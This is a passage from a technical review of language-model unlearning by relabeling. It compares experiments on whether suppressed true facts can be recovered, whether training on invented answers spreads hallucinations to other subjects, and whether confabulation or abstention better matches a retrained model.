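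The RIA result is harder to interpret than the other two. Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy before the retraining, but RIA lowered it less, so some of the accuracy "recovered" after RIA had never been lost. This is a poor result for RIA as an unlearning method, and it means the experiment doesn't test a stronger form of relabeling such as AltPO, which also trains the model to make the true answer less likely.

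Deeb and Roger also tried applying the loss only to the year in each sentence, in case training on the surrounding words was interfering. This did not significantly change the results for gradient difference or RIA.

A low recovery rate wouldn't prove removal either. If a model covered each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering the facts in $T$ might leave those in $V$ covered. To check the test against selective hiding, Deeb and Roger built a model in which unlearning could hide facts but not remove them. They taught it invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

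### Taking a false answer away again

If a false answer only covers the true one, removing the false answer might bring the truth back. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They taught Llama 3 falsehoods about these people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then tried to make it unlearn the falsehoods.

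GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing the falsehoods, and each falsehood appeared about 60 times. Some versions of the passages also included true statements about unrelated subjects. Surprisingly, this padding made training on the falsehoods more effective. Accuracy on the 1,051 facts fell from 66% to 61% without padding, and to 44% with the most padding.

The unlearning algorithms then received the false passages but no documents with the correct facts. In a version with four unrelated facts per passage, training on the false passages had lowered accuracy to 46%. NPO raised it to 63%, nearly the original level, while gradient ascent lowered it further to 35%. The next table covers only questions that the original model answered correctly and the model trained on false passages did not. The KL method moves the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from its predictions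 before unlearning.

| Unlearning method | True answer returns | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

NPO training did not include the true answers, so in most of these cases the model must still have retained them. Gradient ascent removed the taught false answers nearly as often, but usually produced another false answer. Rezaei and colleagues found that gradient ascent spread probability over other plausible answers, whereas NPO returned it to the original answer. Facts that the original model had learned well, such as citizenship, came back more often than causes of death or awards.

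The recovery is less surprising given that Rezaei and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Everything the original weights had encoded about Mandela was therefore still there. The experiment shows that a model can give a false answer while still holding the true one, but it gives less evidence about how often the truth would survive if training changed all the weights.

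In a second experiment, none of the three algorithms restored the true answers. Rezaei and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five of the famous people, so that every "John" might become Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on these five people fell from 67% to 31%, and after unlearning it was between 28% and 32% for every algorithm. If the original weights were again fixed, as in the main experiment, the model still stored the true facts, so failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone.

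### AltPO and UNDIAL after relearning

Neither of these papers tests the more elaborate relabeling methods, but Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) include AltPO and UNDIAL in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied a series of unlearning requests for scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly retrained the model. The table shows accuracy on the text to be forgotten. Yi-6B, which they used in most of their experiments on this text, scored 78.9% before unlearning.

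| Learning rate | AltPO, unlearned | AltPO, retrained | UNDIAL, unlearned | UNDIAL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 41.7% | 77.6% | 46.5% | 79.5% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 19.8% | 75.9% | 27.4% | 79.1% |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.9% | 61.3% |

Accuracy returned almost completely at the two lower learning rates. At the highest, it returned only partly, but the model was also badly damaged. AltPO's accuracy on text it should have kept had fallen to 11.6%, compared with 65.5% for the original Yi-6B.

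This is weaker evidence that the true answer is still in the model than Deeb and Roger's test provides, because the retraining used the forgotten texts themselves and may have taught them to the model again.

Xu and colleagues partly address this with a model unlearned by gradient ascent, whose accuracy on the forgotten text had fallen to zero. Retraining it on the same amount of unrelated text raised the accuracy to 66%. The unrelated text can't have retaught the model the abstracts, but it may have restored its general ability to predict English and code, which would also raise this score.

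One model was trained on random labels, a crude kind of relabeling in which the labels aren't chosen to be plausible. After 100 requests at the middle learning rate, accuracy on the forgotten text was 0.1%, and retraining brought it back to 80.8%. At the highest rate it recovered to only 4.3%, but accuracy on the retained text stayed below 3% too, so the forgetting lasted because the training had ruined the model.

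### True and false statements from the same model

The true answer can also surface without retraining. Other researchers have probed the model that Eldan and Russinovich released and drawn out true Harry Potter facts. *The Limits of Obliviate* (Shah and Le, 2025) examines how such facts appear alongside false ones, both in that model and in three others that Shah and Le unlearned with their own implementation of the method.

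Three judge models estimated how much of each response was correct information about the subject, how much was plausible but incorrect information about it, and how much was unrelated or incoherent fabrication. With prompts that appealed to authority, about 25% of the content was correct on average, 12% was unrelated or incoherent, and the remaining 63% or so was plausible but incorrect. When the same requests used emotional language, only 3% of the content was correct.

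These figures support the claim that one model can mix truth and invention, but they don't reliably measure the share of plausible falsehoods. The judges' instructions define the middle group as "subjective or unverifiable" and put anything "fabricated or false" in the last group. A judge following them would count a made-up best friend for Harry as a fabrication, and a remark about how sad Harry must feel as middle-group content. This might explain why emotional prompts got so little correct content and so little fabrication.

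Shah and Le mainly study entanglement, meaning how closely the names in a prompt are connected in the source material. For Harry Potter, they built a network of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, linking those that appear in the same chapters. They did something similar for US senators. They then rewrote 100 prompts to name more of these closely connected things, and removed names from another 100.

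In the relabeled models, adding names raised the average probability of a factual answer from 0.11 to 0.69, and removing them lowered it from 0.74 to 0.12. This is consistent with relabeling having left the associations between the names in place. In models unlearned by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing their other predictions, by contrast, adding names lowered the probability from 0.13 to 0.04. But the longer prompts also supply true details, and a model could earn credit just by repeating them. One rewrite, for example, adds the name of a protective spell and the battle in which Hermione cast it.

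Results on direct questions also suggest that relabeling covers the true answers less well than gradient ascent does. In Llama-2-13B, relabeling lowered recall of facts about senators by only 5 percentage points, compared with 27 for gradient ascent with the penalty. However, Shah and Le's description of their implementation doesn't mention the dictionary of generic names, which accounted for most of the effect in Eldan and Russinovich's ablation. The results from their three additional models may therefore understate what the full method can do.

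### Facts learned only by fine-tuning

The best evidence that relabeling can remove a fact comes from a fourth dataset in Deeb and Roger's experiments. It pairs random names with random birth years, which Llama learned by fine-tuning just before unlearning. The recovery rate for these facts was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and RIA.

That is close to guessing. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its accuracy reached 31% at best. Removal is also more plausible here because retraining did recover birthdays from the model with the frozen layers, where they were certain to be in the weights.

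This finding comes from a single dataset, and an earlier version of that dataset gave the opposite result. There, some names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the forgotten information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates. Once they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information unlearned with gradient difference or RIA.

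Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, the TOFU benchmark is an easy test of removal, because a model learns about TOFU's invented authors only through fine-tuning. AltPO's good scores on TOFU may not carry over to a real person or a famous novel that the model encountered throughout pretraining.

For those subjects, the true answer comes from pretraining and the false one from fine-tuning, so the false one may be easier to remove. The RESTOR results are consistent with this, since NPO removed nearly all of the taught falsehoods.

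## Do the inventions spread to other subjects?

A developer who trains a model to write false statements about Stephen King wants to change only its answers about him. Ye and colleagues suspect that such training often increases false answers on other subjects too, an effect they call hallucination spillover. They compare it with a known side effect of refusal training, which can make a model decline harmless questions about unrelated things.

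To look for this, they added new measures to RWKU, the benchmark about real public figures, and ran seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Gradient ascent and NPO are suppression methods. Two others train the model to refuse, one by ordinary fine-tuning and the other by DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer. The other three use relabeling: ordinary fine-tuning on invented passages about the person ("plain relabeling" below), DPO with invented passages as the preferred text, and AltPO.

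### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Any training that wrecks a model will also make it forget, so Ye and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting. They call the result the retain cost:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the fall in accuracy on questions about the forgotten people, and $\Delta_r$ is the fall on RWKU's questions about neighbouring knowledge. With plain relabeling, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 0.923 to 0.624 on the forgotten people and from 0.921 to 0.532 on neighbouring knowledge. The retain cost is therefore $0.389 / 0.299 = 1.30$, which means accuracy fell more on the neighbouring knowledge the model should have kept than on the forgotten people.

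| Method | Forgetting, Llama 3 | Neighbour damage, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.455 | 0.128 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.572 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, fine-tuning | 0.406 | 0.179 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Refusal, DPO | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Plain relabeling | 0.299 | 0.389 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Relabeling, DPO | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
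| AltPO | 0.643 | 0.394 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

All three relabeling methods had higher retain costs than the other methods on both models. But a high retain cost can come from weak forgetting as well as from heavy damage. AltPO and plain relabeling did almost the same damage to Llama 3, and AltPO's retain cost was less than half that of plain relabeling only because it made the model forget more than twice as much.

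Older results show a similar pattern. The changes that Jin and colleagues reported for Llama 3 in 2024 give a ratio of 0.94 for DPO toward fabricated descriptions, 0.34 for NPO and 0.31 for gradient ascent. For Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, the ratios are 0.72, 0.25 and 0.27. The agreement is reassuring because these runs changed all the weights, whereas Ye and colleagues used LoRA. But the ratio can vary for the same method. When Jin and colleagues used LoRA, which changed Llama 3 much less, the ratio for DPO was 0.50.

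Ye and colleagues used questions on other subjects, from a benchmark called HaluEval, to test how far the damage reaches. The neighbouring questions aren't enough to measure this, because a model that has lost its knowledge of Stephen King might also lose the cast of *The Shining*, which is closely connected to him.

### A large fall on HaluEval

Ye and colleagues report a "non-hallucination rate" on HaluEval, where higher is better:

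| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal, fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| Refusal, DPO | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| Plain relabeling | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| Relabeling, DPO | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |

On Llama 3, the two suppression methods lowered the rate by about 0.05, while every relabeling method lowered it by at least 0.25.

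The hallucination cost is this fall divided by the amount of forgetting. The retain cost is calculated the same way for neighbouring knowledge. AltPO lowered Llama 3's rate by 0.254 and its accuracy on the forgotten people by 0.643, so its hallucination cost is $0.254/0.643 = 0.395$. NPO's is $0.046/0.572 = 0.080$, about a fifth of AltPO's.

Some of the published costs don't match the published falls. For plain relabeling on Llama 3, the published cost is 1.235, but dividing the falls gives $0.326/0.299 = 1.09$. For DPO toward invented passages, the published cost is 0.499, but the division gives 0.467. The corrected values wouldn't change the conclusion, since plain relabeling would still have by far the highest cost on Llama 3.

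Mistral's results are less clear. Plain relabeling and refusal training with DPO lowered its rate by similar amounts (0.113 and 0.104). Their hallucination costs differ (0.769 and 0.428) because plain relabeling achieved much less forgetting (0.147 compared with 0.243). The evidence for spillover on Mistral therefore depends on AltPO, which lowered the rate by 0.253, and on DPO toward invented passages, which lowered it by 0.484.

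Some of the fall might just be general damage, since the relabeling methods also did the most harm to neighbouring knowledge. Mistral allows a rough check because three methods damaged its neighbouring knowledge by nearly the same amount. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy there by 0.241, refusal fine-tuning by 0.250 and plain relabeling by 0.235. On HaluEval, they lowered the rate by 0.047, 0.055 and 0.113 respectively, so relabeling did about twice as much harm as either of the others. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that the false targets do some harm beyond general damage.

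Ye and colleagues also want to separate spillover from ordinary forgetting, but their formal definition doesn't distinguish them. It counts any increase in the probability that the model's answer differs from the correct one, so refusals and nonsense count too.

### What does the HaluEval score measure?

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can recognize false content in text they are given. They had ChatGPT write 30,000 plausible but false answers, dialogue replies and summaries as counterparts to correct ones. For example, the correct answer to a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 is Conservative, and the false answer is Labour. They also collected 5,000 of ChatGPT's own responses to ordinary requests, and human labellers found hallucinations in 977 (19.5%).

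In the usual HaluEval test, the model classifies a text as containing a hallucination or not. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing model safety, scores HaluEval as the share of texts that the model classifies correctly. This score doesn't measure how often the model itself makes things up.

Ye and colleagues don't explain, in the paper or its appendix, how they calculated their rate. Their description of HaluEval mentions only the ordinary requests with ChatGPT's responses. If they asked the models to classify these responses as hallucinated or not, the score would depend heavily on which answer a model tends to give. A model that always answered "no hallucination" would be right about 80% of the time, and one that always answered "hallucination" about 20%. In the original experiments, Llama 2 scored 20.46% on this part and Vicuna, another openly available chat model, scored 19.48%, almost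 exactly what a model would get by always answering "hallucination". Llama 3's fall from 0.708 to 0.382 could then mean that relabeling made it answer "hallucination" more often, even if its own answers were no less accurate.

Ye and colleagues may instead have had the models answer the requests and then checked the answers for false content. This would explain why refusal training raised Llama 3's rate to 0.918, since a model that declines a question makes no false claim. Ye and colleagues similarly suggest that HaluEval's scoring may have favored excessive refusals. But refusal training lowered Mistral's rate, so this explanation doesn't cover both models.

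If the relabeled models wrote the false content, the fall is strong evidence of spillover. If they only misjudged ChatGPT's text, the fall is evidence of some other change, which a user asking factual questions might never notice.

General-knowledge questions avoid this difficulty because the model has to produce the answer. Jin and colleagues tested their unlearned models on TriviaQA, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. Llama 3 scored 53.5 before unlearning and 25.8 after full training toward fabricated descriptions with DPO. NPO lowered the score to 41.2 and gradient ascent to 52.5, while refusal training raised it to 59.3. Jin and colleagues think DPO lowered the score because rewarding the model for fabricating facts about the target encourages hallucination in general.

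This is probably the most direct evidence of spillover to distant subjects, but it isn't consistent. With LoRA, the same DPO method left Llama 3 at 55.5, slightly above its original score, although the model had also forgotten much less. Phi-3 scored 15.1 both before and after full training toward fabricated descriptions, but its starting score may have been too low to fall much further.

The plain relabeling that Ye and colleagues used seems to have had a smaller effect on TriviaQA. In a separate experiment, their relabeled Llama 3 scored 0.475. They don't give the original model's score, but they used Jin and colleagues' code, and the corresponding figure would be 0.535. The score would then have fallen by about six points, compared with 33 on HaluEval. If relabeling had made Llama 3 invent answers to a large share of ordinary questions, its general knowledge score would probably have fallen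 further.

### One person, two birthplaces

Ye and colleagues also try to explain why relabeling does so much damage to neighbouring knowledge. They attribute this to knowledge conflict, meaning contradictions among the substitute answers. Stephen King might be born in Beijing in one training passage and in London in another. The contradiction can also be indirect: if one passage changes the identity of his father and another that of his grandfather, the new father and grandfather may not fit into the same family.

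They look for conflict in the gradients. A passage's gradient $g$ records how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that passage. For two passages, the cosine similarity of the gradients is

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert \, \lVert g_2\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the weight changes from training on two passages is 1 if the changes are in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Ye and colleagues computed it for pairs of true passages about a person and for pairs of invented passages. Fewer than 10% of the true pairs had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the invented pairs.

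They then built a set of invented passages without contradictions. They extracted facts such as the person's birthplace, education and family from a biography, and used a language model to change these facts together, so that someone born in Beijing also comes from China. The model then wrote 500 passages from the new profile. They used a text search to check that each passage matched the profile, and discarded and rewrote any that didn't. With these passages, the average similarity was 0.694, with almost no negative pairs.

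The test shows that the passages conflict, but it is less clear that the conflict does harm. Suppose a model can complete "Stephen King was born in" with only Portland, Beijing or London, and consider the gradients of the loss with respect to the three logits. At the start, the model gives Portland, the true answer, a probability of 100%. Training on the Beijing passage raises Beijing's logit and lowers Portland's, and training on the London passage raises London's and lowers Portland's. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is +0.5, because both passages lower Portland's logit. Later, when the model gives Beijing and London 50% each, the similarity is −1, because raising either city's probability now means lowering the other's. But the average loss on the two passages is also lowest at this point, so the gradients cancel and the model stops changing.

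Ye and colleagues measured the gradients only after 100 steps of training on invented passages, so some of the negative similarity could come from a compromise of this kind. The early training may also have affected the comparison with true passages by making their gradients more alike, since all of them would tend to pull the model back toward what it knew before.

A better test is whether consistent passages improve unlearning. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 on mixtures with different shares of consistent passages. The last column shows the retain cost, calculated from their accuracy figures with the original model's 0.923 and 0.921 as starting points.

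| Consistent passages | Accuracy, forgotten people | Accuracy, neighbours | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.510 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.503 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.508 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.513 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

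Accuracy on the forgotten people stayed near 0.5 for every mixture of consistent and contradictory passages, and fell to 0.376 with consistent passages alone. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages weakens unlearning.

The benefit looks more modest when measured by retain cost. Going from 90% to 100% consistent passages made the model forget more, but it also lost more neighbouring knowledge, and the retain cost fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. That is still about twice the retain cost of gradient ascent or NPO. The 0% row should resemble plain relabeling in the earlier comparison, but its retain cost is 0.80, while plain relabeling's was 1.30. Ye and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is larger than the whole improvement from removing conflicts. They used one fixed random seed and report no spread between runs, so it is hard to say how much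 of the improvement is noise.

AltPO is another reason to doubt that contradictions are the main cause of the damage. It trains the model on several incompatible answers to each question, yet it had the lowest retain cost of the three relabeling methods on both models. On TOFU, Mekala and colleagues found that using five alternative answers instead of one left model utility unchanged. AltPO also trains the model away from the true answer, so it isn't a pure test of contradictions, but contradictory answers evidently don't always ruin a model.

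These results don't show whether consistent falsehoods spread less to other subjects. Ye and colleagues give no HaluEval result for the consistent passages, even in the appendix. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed between mixtures, but every model in the table had been through relabeling, so the similar scores don't show that relabeling is harmless. The TriviaQA score was lowest with fully consistent passages, so removing the contradictions may not have helped general knowledge and may even have harmed it slightly.

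Ye and colleagues argue that spillover is a worse side effect than excessive refusal, because some further training on unrelated questions can partly correct a model that refuses too much. They expect that making a model that invents answers truthful again would take far more work. This seems plausible, but they don't try to repair any of the relabeled models.

### Why AltPO looks harmless on TOFU

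AltPO didn't lower model utility in Mekala and colleagues' TOFU experiments. Ye and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 3's scores by more than 0.25 on HaluEval and nearly 0.4 on neighbouring knowledge, but both results could be right.

Part of the difference may come from the training data. TOFU supplies correct answers about other authors for AltPO's retain term, but RWKU supplies no text to retain. Ye and colleagues don't mention adding any, so they may have run AltPO without its main protection against inventions spreading to other subjects. Relabeling lowered model utility on TOFU when Gu and colleagues used no retained data.

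TOFU's questions about retained authors also come from the same collection as the examples in that protective term, so a good score on them shows that the protection works where the developer has applied it. The questions on real authors and world facts are a fairer test of other subjects, but model utility combines them with the retained authors in a single number, so a gain elsewhere could hide a small loss on world facts.

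The score also doesn't measure whether the whole answer is true. Suppose the model correctly names an author's birthplace and then adds an invented prize. If the score measures word overlap by recall, as in TOFU's usual version, the added sentence does not lower it.

Model utility also includes no questions that the model should decline to answer, so it would miss a model that used to admit ignorance about obscure people and now invents careers for them. Spillover could easily take this form. TOFU is poorly suited to testing for it, because its starting model has already learned to answer every question about an unfamiliar author with definite facts.

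### Fine-tuning on new facts

Before anyone measured spillover from unlearning, researchers had asked the more general question of whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate about things it does know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, using Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked each question many times with different example prompts and counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the correct answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

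The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple linear formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as shares of the training set, and accuracy is in per cent. If half the training set consists of unknown facts and the model learns all of them, the formula predicts a loss of about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The effect was much larger when Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. Accuracy on facts that the model had originally known very well fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

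The harm also extended to different kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are located, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. The estimated effect was smaller for these other questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Gekhman and colleagues took this to support the idea that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no grounds for.

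They then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it, but the model declined more than 40% of the test questions. This agrees with the comparison of refusal training and relabeling on Llama 3, where refusal training didn't lead to more false answers.

Gekhman and colleagues taught the model true facts that it didn't know, while relabeling teaches false ones that contradict what it does know. They decided against using invented facts because these might behave differently from real ones. They also tested only one model.

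Later work has mostly agreed with them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies in which models hallucinated more after training on facts they didn't know, whether in short answers, long texts or general instruction data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages knowledge of individuals from pretraining, and that mixing in old examples helps only partly. A retain term like AltPO's may therefore reduce spillover without preventing it.

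*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. If this also happens with substitute targets, a model trained to say that one author's father was a florist might start to name florists elsewhere. Researchers could check for this by comparing a relabeled model's mistakes on other subjects with its training targets.

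### A habit of inventing, or confused names?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation from the earlier experiment's. They worked mainly with Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. When the training set contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other facts the model had known well fell from 93% to 78%. It stayed at about 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

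To find out why, the researchers made up places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names that combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real locations by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done equal harm, because the training was otherwise the same.

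Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were partly realistic and partly code, and measured how closely the model's internal representations of them resembled those of real cities. These results are for 10,000 new places:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
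| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each answer under a subject's internal representation, or key. If the model learns that a new subject $j$ has answer $a$, the score of a possible answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the two keys, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the directions the model uses to output the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average direction of its current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the keys. Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The random code overlaps much less with Milan, so learning that the code is in Greece raises that score less.

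If relabeling works in the same way, false statements about Stephen King should most harm knowledge of similar people, such as other American novelists, and do much less harm to knowledge of distant subjects. This fits the heavy damage to RWKU's neighbouring questions, but it fits less well with the large falls on HaluEval, which covers many topics, unless the benchmark's scoring causes those falls. Relabeling one novelist and then testing the model on other novelists, scientists and rivers could separate the two explanations.

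The memory explanation doesn't easily explain why Ye and colleagues' relabeled models were so badly damaged. Their training used LoRA to change only parts of the attention layers, which move information between the words of a text. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, their model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. The two studies used different models, and Ye and colleagues trained on long passages instead of one-word answers, so the results may not be comparable. But if relabeling can do this much harm without storing many new facts, a change in the model's general tendency to invent remains a possible cause.

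Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage in their own experiments. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts, then penalized later training for moving the model's predictions away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. To use this method for relabeling, a developer would have to apply the penalty only to text about subjects other than the person to be forgotten, because the saved copy still gives true answers about that person and the penalty would pull the model back toward them.

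## Is a model that confabulates what successful unlearning should produce?

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has succeeded if the model gives made-up answers only about the person it was meant to forget. Some judge an unlearned model by how closely it resembles one retrained without that person's data, and the retrained model may also give made-up answers about them. Others think the model should answer "I don't know."

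### The argument from the retrained model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strictest version of the first view. They want researchers to use the term "machine unlearning" only for matching a retrained model. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set, and $\Theta_S$ a model trained on data $S$. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce many slightly different models, and $\mathcal{L}$ denotes their distribution. If unlearning turns $\Theta_D$ into $\Theta'$, it succeeds approximately when

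$$\mathrm{Dist}\left(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\right) \le \tau$$

Here Dist is some measure of difference and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A researcher can compare either the models' weights or their answers to a chosen set of prompts. The definition doesn't require the answers to be true. If retrained models usually make up birthplaces for unfamiliar authors, an unlearned model that never does so is a poor match for them.

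Maini and colleagues have the same aim for TOFU, where an ideal model would behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Mekala and colleagues add that any language model should give plausible answers that fit the question, even about people it has never encountered. They therefore count coherent answers about forgotten authors as useful "even if those responses are hallucinated".

In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked several unlearned models for the birthplace of Evelyn Desmet, a TOFU author born in Brussels. The model unlearned with ULD answered "London, England". ULD, a method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts the assistant's logits from the main model's. It also had the highest forget quality in the comparison, at 0.89.

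ULD's own paper reports a forget quality of 0.99 when the model has two authors to forget. With more authors, ULD's answers overlap with the correct ones about as much as the retrained model's do, which counts in ULD's favour. Other methods had much lower overlap because they mostly produced nonsense. If the aim were only to avoid correct answers, the lowest overlap would be best.

### A different confabulation is not a match

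Even if the retrained model confabulates, another confabulating model can behave very differently. The table below shows invented probabilities for answers to a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The last column gives each model's total variation distance from the retrained model, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their rows. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no overlap.

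| Model | Civil engineer (true) | Teacher | Doctor | Florist | "I don't know" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Relabeled, one substitute | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Relabeled, several substitutes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

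The model trained on one substitute is slightly further from the retrained model than the original model was, because it assigns far too much probability to "florist". Training on several substitutes brings the model much closer to the retrained one.

The retrained model in this example also names the true profession 20% of the time, by chance. A faithful imitation would do the same, so a method that trains the model away from the true answer, as AltPO does, can push the rate too low. Yoon and colleagues similarly point out that a retrained model may get some answers partly right, while a model that refuses everything scores close to zero on word overlap and so appears to have unlearned better.

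Yoon and colleagues don't count relabeling as unlearning. They class Eldan and Russinovich's method as knowledge editing, which overwrites what a model says without removing the influence of the forget set. They class "I don't know" training as behavioural refusal, which they don't count as unlearning either. On their view, confabulation can be an acceptable by-product of removing data, but this doesn't justify training a model to confabulate.

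Their definition is also hard to apply to someone like Stephen King. A request to forget him might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film versions, and a developer would have to find all the relevant training data before retraining without it. RWKU has no retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues say it measures suppression of knowledge. For the people in that benchmark, the claim that a retrained model would have invented an answer is a guess.

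### What a retrained model says depends on its later training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, first on a huge collection of text and last on examples of good answers. Retraining it without the text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa leaves the later stages in place. Fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the retrained model will probably invent a profession for her father if these stages contain only definite answers, as TOFU's do, and abstain if they teach it to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar names.

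Suppose that, in the invented example, the later training makes the retrained model abstain 90% of the time and divide the other 10% among the professions in the same proportions as before. The model that always abstains is now the closest match, even though the forget set has not changed. Its distance from the retrained model falls from 1.00 to 0.10, while the distance for the model trained on several substitutes rises from 0.20 to 0.90.

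Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks stop rewarding guesses. If that happened, retrained models would presumably abstain more often. TOFU's retrained model invents answers with fairly high confidence, so a method tuned to imitate it would then be imitating the wrong behavior.

A developer might choose the abstention examples by checking which questions the model can't answer. The original model knew about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so the check would not select questions about her. A model retrained without her data would fail these questions, so the same check might select them. To get a proper reference model, the developer would also have to repeat the later stages, including the choice of examples, because the old examples depend on the data to be removed.

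### Does abstention give the removal away?

Mekala and colleagues' second argument for coherent answers is privacy, since an outsider can infer from gibberish about one person that the developer removed information about that person. Gibberish also makes membership inference (working out whether particular data were in a training set) easier.

An "I don't know" might give the removal away too. The experiment with only two authors to forget is the most informative, because GPT-4o mini rated all the answers of the model trained on "I don't know" targets coherent and consistent with the question. The model still scored only 0.0000066 on cleanness indistinguishability, which uses a gibberish classifier to compare it with the retrained model, while NPO scored 0.44 and AltPO 0.72. The test could therefore distinguish it from the retrained model even when its answers were readable. This may be because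 the classifier gives similar scores to similar stock phrases, while the retrained model's answers vary more.

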